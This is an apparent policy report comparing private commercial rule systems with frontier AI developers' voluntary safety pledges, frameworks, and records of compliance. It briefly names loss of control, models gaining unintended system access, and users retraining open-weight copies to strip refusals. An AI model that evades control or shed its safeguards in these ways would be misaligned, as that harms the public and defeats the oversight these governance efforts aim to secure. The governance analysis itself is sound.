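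This is close to the model of Milgrom and colleagues, in which a private judge records unpaid judgments and traders shun anyone on the record, but a cotton merchant with an unpaid award can also have a court enter it as a judgment. Merchants rarely need to do this, perhaps because expulsion is enough or because losers know what a court would do next. Researchers cannot fully separate the two explanations using the files.

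New York's diamond dealers rely even more on reputation, as *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) showed. When dealers join the city's Diamond Dealers Club, they agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators. The arbitrators keep a case secret if the loser pays. If he does not, the club posts his name where other dealers will see it and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Many of the dealers also belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish communities, so a dealer who cheated could lose his social standing as well as his trade. The AI industry, like most others, lacks ties of this kind.

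### Domain names

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, or UDRP, deals with people who register web addresses that copy somebody else's trademark. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the domain-name system, adopted it in 1999. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, had proposed it after a study that the US government called for.

ICANN binds domain name owners to its Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy through a chain of contracts. It requires the companies that sell names ending in .com and many other suffixes to include the policy in their terms, which every registrant must accept. A trademark holder can file a complaint with an approved body without having signed anything beforehand, and that body appoints one or three panellists. To win, the trademark holder must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark,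 that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant both registered and used it in bad faith.

The panel can only cancel the domain name or transfer it. The registrar, the company that registered the name, carries out the decision after ten business days unless the registrant has sued in a court that the policy designates. That court can consider the whole dispute afresh. If the registrant does not sue, the decision takes effect whether or not he accepts it. ICANN can enforce decisions without the New York Convention or a boycott because a domain name must be on its register to work.

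### How often do businesses choose rules without a state?

Parties very rarely choose non-national rules to govern a whole contract. Cuniberti examined ICC statistics on the 8,911 requests for arbitration it received from 1999 to 2012. The parties had named a governing law in 80 to 85 percent of cases, and it was nearly always a national one. English and Swiss law were the most common choices, each with more than a tenth of the cases. Parties chose non-national rules in only 148 contracts, or 1.7 percent. In about half of those, they chose the UN convention on international sales, a treaty among states that might have applied anyway. Without those contracts, the share falls below 1 percent.

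The sample is limited to contracts that led to a dispute. Cuniberti suspects that this exaggerates the demand for non-national rules, because their vagueness gives both sides hope of winning and so encourages them to fight. He also thinks the parties probably knew they could choose non-national rules, since the contracts typically involved millions of dollars and the parties knew enough to choose ICC arbitration.

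Christopher Drahozal had reached a similar conclusion in 2005, arguing that the *lex mercatoria* had lost whatever practical significance it once had and that lawyers kept the idea alive partly to advertise themselves as arbitrators. Cuniberti agrees about the parties but thinks the doctrine still matters, because arbitrators regularly use it when a contract names no law. It gives them more discretion and spares them from applying an unfamiliar foreign law. The ICC benefits too, since a model contract costs less to produce if its drafters can sidestep each country's mandatory rules. The people who promote private rules may therefore be serving themselves more than the businesses that have to follow them.

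*One More Time With Feeling* rejects the claim that the law merchant plays little or no part in modern disputes. Both sides can be right if they have different uses of private rules in mind. Businesses use privately written rules all the time, as the banks and cotton merchants do, but seldom use them to replace national law altogether.

The evidence on custom is also discouraging. Praštalo describes a group of sceptics, represented mainly by Bernstein, who regard trade usages as largely a fiction. In a 1999 article, Bernstein studied American trade associations that had tried to write down the customs of the hay, grain, textile and silk trades. Their members often disagreed about what the custom was, even on basic terms, and some associations never reached a consensus. Much of what a judge might take for general practice was local or specific to particular pairs of firms.

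Cotton arbitrators relied on written terms more than on custom. The Memphis tribunal issued 91 opinions from 1944 to 1991, and only three mentioned custom. The tribunal for disputes between merchants and mills would not let custom override a written rule. One of its retired members told Bernstein that custom and the background of a deal were "infinitely variable", so the arbitrators looked at the contract and then at the trade rules.

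### Law without a state, or law beyond it?

The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner calls the *lex mercatoria* the most successful example of global law without a state. He builds on Eugen Ehrlich, an Austrian jurist who argued a century ago that law grows out of social life more than out of legislation. Teubner has to explain how a contract can be law if no outside legal system makes it valid. He answers that the contract refers the question to arbitrators, who rule on its validity. This reasoning is circular, since the arbitrators get their authority from the same contract, but Teubner thinks the arrangement works in practice once the parties treat the arbitrators as an outside authority.

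Critics reply that any existing law merchant is really state law, because it depends on national rules about freedom of contract and on national courts to enforce awards. Michaels (2007), in *The True Lex Mercatoria*, thinks both camps ask the wrong question. He argues that a law merchant without states is possible in theory, but that the one businesses use, which he calls a law "beyond, not without, the state", freely combines national and non-national elements.

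The working systems fit Michaels's description better. Even the trades with the most complete private rules attach them to a national law. Grain traders around the world use model contracts governed by English law. Banks and funds that trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) use a master agreement from their own association. The association had more than 800 members in 58 countries when Cuniberti wrote. Its agreement also names a national law, and users take their disputes to national courts. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, an American bankruptcy court refused to enforce some of the agreement's standard terms. The association lobbies governments to change such laws, as Cuniberti recounts, and does not claim to stand above them.

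The diamond and cotton trades are better evidence for Teubner, since their members usually comply without a court order. But they show only that a trade can run with little help from the state, not that it has a separate legal system.

Technical coordination often needed states as well. Block-Lieb, in *International Commercial Law and Innovation in Global Digital Markets*, argues that digital markets grew because of international law and organisations. Her history begins with the telegraph. Inventors and companies used competing equipment and codes, and operators in Europe had to stop messages at some borders and translate them into the next country's system. Treaties between pairs of states did not fully solve the problem, and in 1865 France invited governments to a conference to agree on common rules.

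### What happens when the harm falls on outsiders

Private commercial rules tend to work when five conditions hold. The participants deal with one another repeatedly, so each has future business to lose. They have agreed to the rules, if only by joining a club or signing a standard contract. Breaches mainly harm people who agreed to the rules. An offender would lose more by being excluded than by complying. Finally, a court can intervene if someone decides to leave the trade and keep the money.

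Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer had skipped a test that all its competitors perform. The hospital has never dealt with the developer, so it can't threaten to stop buying. They have no arbitration agreement either, so the hospital can't get an award to enforce under the New York Convention. The developer's customers and suppliers could still hurt it by refusing to deal with it, but they have lost nothing and may like that the model reached the market sooner. The hospital could go to court, but only under some country's negligence law, where the private norm would matter only as evidence of what a careful developer does.

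The amount of compensation is also a problem, because the cotton rules deliberately pay less than the full loss. When a seller breaks a contract, the buyer gets the difference between the contract price and the market price plus a trivial penalty, and cannot claim for knock-on losses such as an idle mill. One buyer asked for $158,500 in such losses and received none of it. Merchants can accept this because each expects to be on both sides of the rule over the years and can adjust prices to it, but a hospital never benefits from the rule in return.

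Outsiders may not discover that a private arrangement harms them. In *Lex Reformatica*, Katyal (2022) asks who wins and who loses when a technology's norms develop without clear legal limits, and discusses a case in which Facebook let advertisers hide housing advertisements from people of particular races. Facebook and its advertisers dealt with each other repeatedly and voluntarily, and neither had a reason to complain. The families who never saw the advertisements had no contract to invoke and were unlikely to notice. A fair-housing organisation eventually sued under public law.

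The domain-name policy is a partial exception because it gives outsiders a remedy. A trademark holder can complain against a registrant it has never met, since every registrant has agreed in advance to answer such complaints. Developers could in principle make the same promise to the public. But ICANN could impose that promise because nobody can have a working domain name without registering it, and nothing comparable controls who may train or release a model. Trademark holders also usually know that someone has copied their name, and transferring the domain to them undoes most of the damage, whereas no panel can undo deaths that a model helped someone cause.

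## What rules do frontier AI developers share, and who is outside them?

The rules that frontier developers share apply only to companies that choose to adopt them. The leading developers have adopted several sets of these rules since 2023, and most now promise to test their models for similar dangers, publish a safety policy and let outsiders examine some of their work. The developers have not agreed on which test result should stop a release. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have supported all five main joint pledges.

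### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone who obtains them can use to run the model. The other commitments were to report publicly on what models can do, reward people who find flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, research social risks, and use AI on large social problems. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined that September.

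These promises mostly applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but nobody was assigned to check whether they did.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes advice on good practice, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities. Like the cotton associations, it brings competitors together to write down how their trade should work, but it has no tribunal that could order a member to pay an award for ignoring its advice.

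The next joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a wider membership. Sixteen companies made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. They included Zhipu from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

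Each of the sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and when a severe risk would become intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could take advice from their home governments about the thresholds, but each set its own, so there was no common limit. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but no inspector would check.

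Frameworks began as the policies of individual companies. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the Seoul summit, where developers jointly promised to publish them. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and California had made them compulsory for large developers.

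### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not limited to hypothetical systems that outthink humans. It calls for four layers of control, which National Law Review sets out:

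1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The named concerns are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
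4. An independent committee of the board reviews the reports of both and makes sure that management acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements. Such arrangements are useful because a manager who wants to release a model on time no longer decides alone whether it is ready. Yet each company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord sets no test of the auditor's independence. It also does not require publication of the results or specify how the board committee should respond to a serious problem. A developer could therefore build all four layers, receive an alarming report, release the model anyway and still plausibly argue that it had kept its word.

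The signatories agreed on dates for some of this work when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

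Reports differ on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The Semafor article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls them official deadlines under a nonbinding accord, which is closer to the White House's wording. The dates still make the promise easier to check, because from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

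### Who signed the Paris call?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, after President Macron of France held a video meeting with about fifty participants. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces a list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The list has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society organisations and ten companies. The companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download.

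Japan probably attended the meeting without signing the call, although Global News lists Japan among its first government endorsers. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the leaders of eight countries at the meeting, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and separately names the same six signatories as the Canadian list. The US Treasury secretary also took part, but the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit. The call remains open to new signatories.

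ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the signatories promised. They will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control over AI systems. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. That would let a buyer or a researcher compare two companies' models directly, which is hard when every developer designs its own report. Developers also promise to tell the public about known risks, give access to qualified independent evaluators and set up ways to interrupt their systems.

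In ABC Color's account, the last promise commits developers to having a mechanism for interrupting a system but leaves open when they must use it. BetaKit describes the promise more broadly, as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong.

Governments also made promises, including secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage that crosses borders, so the call is only partly a private norm. It has no enforcement procedure, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks the power to compel compliance. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

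### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

AI companies appear to have agreed to the Dumfries House Principles without signing them. King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks that produced ten principles. The King launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories. But LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports only that companies agreed on the principles, and the Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV reports only that the companies' representatives attended the launch.

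Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) is the only account to report outright that no company formally signed. It also reports that royal sources regard the companies' attendance and help with the drafting as signs of voluntary support. This fits the other accounts better than the possibility that companies signed at a ceremony and most reporters failed to mention it. Whether they signed matters much less here than it would for a contract, because the principles impose no reporting duty that a signature could have strengthened.

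Some of the content is more specific than the "prudence at the frontier" quoted earlier. Humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and merely signing off on a machine's choice is not enough. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another line, that developers and those who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A hospital harmed by a criminal's use of a model could not work out from that line how much the developer owed.

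The companies left the decision on the most serious dangers to governments. Under the principles, red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement.

The table shows which companies supported each joint pledge. Cohere and Nvidia joined the 2023 commitments in their second round.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris call 2026 | Named at the Dumfries launch |
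|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
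| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

The Seoul commitments come closest to an industry-wide rule and are the only ones with a Chinese signatory. The 2026 pledges are more detailed about outside checks but have fewer signatories, from a less international group.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a permanent body to develop shared rules. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. It would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying the money would "likely mostly come from industry", since the body would need expensive experts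 and computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

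The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and 李 lists four planned functions. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This fourth function could turn a promise such as "independent evaluation" into steps that an outsider could check. Certified auditors would fill one of the accord's gaps if the signatories agreed to use them.

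The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center, a government body, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

Settling membership is harder still, because whoever defines a frontier model decides which companies face the tests. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, though a developer whose models passed a capability threshold might come under the standards later. Critics fear that the standards will keep smaller competitors out of the market. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those developers, but it has also signed three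 of the five pledges in the table, so his complaint is about who writes the rules rather than whether there should be any.

The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which a federal agency oversees. Joining the new authority is voluntary, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

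The AI safety group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning appears not to have launched by early December 2026. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a target of the end of the year or early 2027. Reports differ on how far the search for leaders had gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) states that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, while 李 reports that they had not yet formally contacted some of the people on their list.

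### Where the frameworks agree

Until a shared body writes standards, most of the detail remains in each developer's own framework. A rule counts as a custom if developers regularly follow it and accept it as an obligation. Five elements are common to most frameworks, but they differ widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

Nearly every framework has capability thresholds, but they measure different things. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable somebody to cause it. xAI's August 2025 framework relies partly on how often a model complies with forbidden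 requests, and the target is fewer than one in twenty. Anthropic's 2025 framework had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although the company tested for cyberattack capabilities.

All five cover biological weapons. A court could probably find that testing for that danger and setting some limit is a trade usage, but no single limit dominates, so nobody could hold xAI to OpenAI's definition of "High".

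Evaluation before release is the practice most likely to qualify as a custom. Developers have promised it since 2023, they regularly publish results when they release a major model, and a business customer can reasonably expect that some testing took place. How often they test during development varies more. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, while Google DeepMind aimed for one after a sixfold increase. If a developer released a powerful model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, an outsider would have a good argument that it broke with the trade's practice, but not if the tests were only a month late.

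The security of model weights is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot inspect it and published policies show only what companies intend. Developers agree that more dangerous models need stronger protection. Anthropic's third safety level, for example, aimed to stop most thieves but not the most capable states. Google DeepMind warned in its framework that one developer's security is worth much less if others do not follow. This is a reason to want a shared norm, but it also suggests that none existed yet.

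Conditions for halting fail the test more clearly. The Seoul signatories promised to stop if they could not bring a risk below their own threshold, but their frameworks attach different consequences to a dangerous result. OpenAI's 2025 version required safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, but required them during development only at the Critical level. It also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that reserves this freedom hardly accepts halting as an obligation to other developers.

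The rules on outside review are changing fastest, and each version requires more than the one before it. In 2023 companies promised external red-teaming, which could mean a few weeks of access for specialists they had picked. Under the Seoul commitments, they were to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part. By the end of 2026 the six signatories of the accord are supposed to have an external auditor, and the companies behind the Paris call have promised to admit independent evaluators. But the audits are so far only promised, and people in the industry will need to see several rounds before they can treat audits as normal.

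### How one pledge spread

The clearest case of a developer copying another's safety promise began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that argued for slower AI development and proposed three steps towards it. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. In his announcement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Amodei said outside evaluators would get "permanent, employee-level access". They could investigate problems as they arose, whereas ordinary testers typically see a nearly finished model for a short time. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

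The promise spread without a treaty or standards committee. Once one developer had made it publicly, its closest competitor would have had to explain why it was less willing to admit outsiders, and matching the promise was easier. An expectation can form this way in an industry with very few companies that watch one another closely.

The other companies followed only in part. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Neither promised to let evaluators work inside his company. Google and xAI accepted an outside auditor when they signed the White House Accord seventeen days after the essay, but the accord doesn't guarantee the auditor any particular level of access. Within three weeks of the essay, six companies had accepted the general idea of outside scrutiny, but only two had agreed to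 have evaluators work inside the company.

It is not yet a custom even between those two. Anthropic presented its commitment as unilateral, not as something it owed to anyone, and a few months is too short a time to show regular conduct. Whether it becomes one will depend largely on practical matters, such as whether evaluators may publish what they find and whether a company can send them away.

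### Meta and the developers of open models

Meta is only partly outside these rules. It made the 2023 and 2024 commitments, published a framework and signed the accord. Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat, and argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Huang made a similar argument at Dumfries House, Freedom Bunker reports. The accord fits that position fairly well, since each company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so Meta has formally accepted some coordination.

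Open-weight developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Some have joined the pledges, including Mistral, Zhipu, and Meta in the years when it released its main models this way. Several of the shared rules are difficult for them to follow because the rules depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, cut off a criminal's account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot do any of this to downloaded copies, and users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

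Mistral and Hugging Face both signed the Paris call, under which developers are to set up ways to interrupt their systems. Mistral can switch off its own service and Hugging Face can remove a download page, but neither can stop copies already running on other people's computers. For open models, a safety norm therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to publish. Testing before release is still possible, and it matters more than for closed models because developers cannot undo a mistake after release.

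Supporters of open models answer that publication also lets independent researchers inspect a system without asking its maker for access. This is a real advantage for outside review, which closed developers are now trying to improve, but it does little to stop people from misusing a dangerous model.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made commitments mostly through Chinese institutions. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and study the risks of frontier systems. Much of this resembles the promises made at the White House in 2023, but there was no close equivalent to the Seoul commitment to halt at a danger threshold.

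In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed Chinese framework for managing frontier risks. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that a developer should not cross, and it covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The method resembles those used by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the framework does not bind other Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

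The alliance also works closely with a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, so its commitments are not purely private. Chinese developers already answer to regulators who can stop them from offering a service to the public, so they may well take an officially favoured pledge more seriously than a foreign one.

American and Chinese developers have adopted similar language but do not belong to the same group. No Chinese company has signed the accord or the Paris call, and none is helping to plan the Standards Authority. So neither an American developer nor a Chinese one has a forum in which to complain that a competitor in the other country skipped a test.

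### When rivals are a few months behind

These gaps damage some norms less than others. If Anthropic and OpenAI report incidents in a common format, their reports help others avoid the same faults even if DeepSeek reports nothing. Outside review likewise protects the customers of every company that accepts it.

If developers agree to withhold dangerous models, a single developer outside the agreement can still release an equally capable one. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. Suppose the members withhold a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and an outsider publishes the weights of an equally capable one seven months later. That delay is valuable if software makers can repair the worst flaws in three months, but it gives much less protection to a hospital that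 needs two years to replace its old machines.

The lead also limits how long a member can pause without falling behind. A developer seven months ahead can pause for two months to build a safeguard and still be five months ahead, but if the safeguard takes nine months, it ends up two months behind. The longer a problem takes to fix, the more ground a member loses by pausing. Anthropic recognised this when it revised its policy in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, stopped promising to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

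A gap of several months has one advantage for safety, which is that developers who follow can read the leaders' published evaluations before they reach the same capability. They can then learn, with little work of their own, which dangers to test for and which safeguards failed. The leaders can make this easier by also publishing their tests and safeguards, although they would have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

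## Do developers keep voluntary commitments?

As far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers have kept many of their voluntary commitments, but they have weakened the one that would cost them most to keep, the commitment to stop when they could not control a danger. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who score what companies publish. These scores can show that a company described its safety tests, but they seldom show whether the tests were sound or changed a decision.

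### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

The most thorough study of the 2023 White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers only the period to the end of 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using only evidence the company itself had published. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

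The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may have improved their conduct, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. The original seven signatories also did better than the eight that joined two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices.

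Results varied widely between promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that generate them and so had nothing to label.

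A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements, and doing so in full could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The study also cannot show how many of these things the companies would have done without the pledge.

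### The grades of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than the pledges. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each. The table shows each company's overall grade and its record on the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework.

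| Company | Overall grade | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral AI | F | Yes | No |

Two years after Seoul, Zhipu and Mistral had still not published a framework. This is the clearest failure to keep a joint pledge, because anyone can check whether the document exists. xAI had published one, but the reviewers found nothing in it that connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI kept its promise to publish but gave little assurance that it would hold back a dangerous model.

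The grades do not measure whether companies kept their commitments. DeepSeek received a failing grade even though it had signed none of the joint international pledges, and companies could earn credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It could not assess investment in protecting model weights either.

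Some of the index's findings about conduct are more informative than its grades. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship model assessed. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had used the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. A company can behave this way and still keep a promise to test before public release.

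The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat from a voluntary commitment is the best documented. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a model's level.

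Williams and Freund trace an exception to the promise through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

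By its own account, Anthropic mostly followed the early policy. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it first applied its third safety level, with filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic adopted expensive safeguards that no law required, but it also eased some rules as they became difficult to meet.

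Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three narrower promises instead:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
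- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither of the promises to delay applies if Anthropic has several close rivals and some of them have weak safeguards, even though that is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

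The new policy requires more reporting. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met one goal, on finding ways around its own filters, almost three months early.

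### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. First, its tests could not show definitively whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

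According to Williams and Freund, another reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since that could require a costly pause. A company's reports can become less reliable when a rule penalizes it for reporting bad news about itself.

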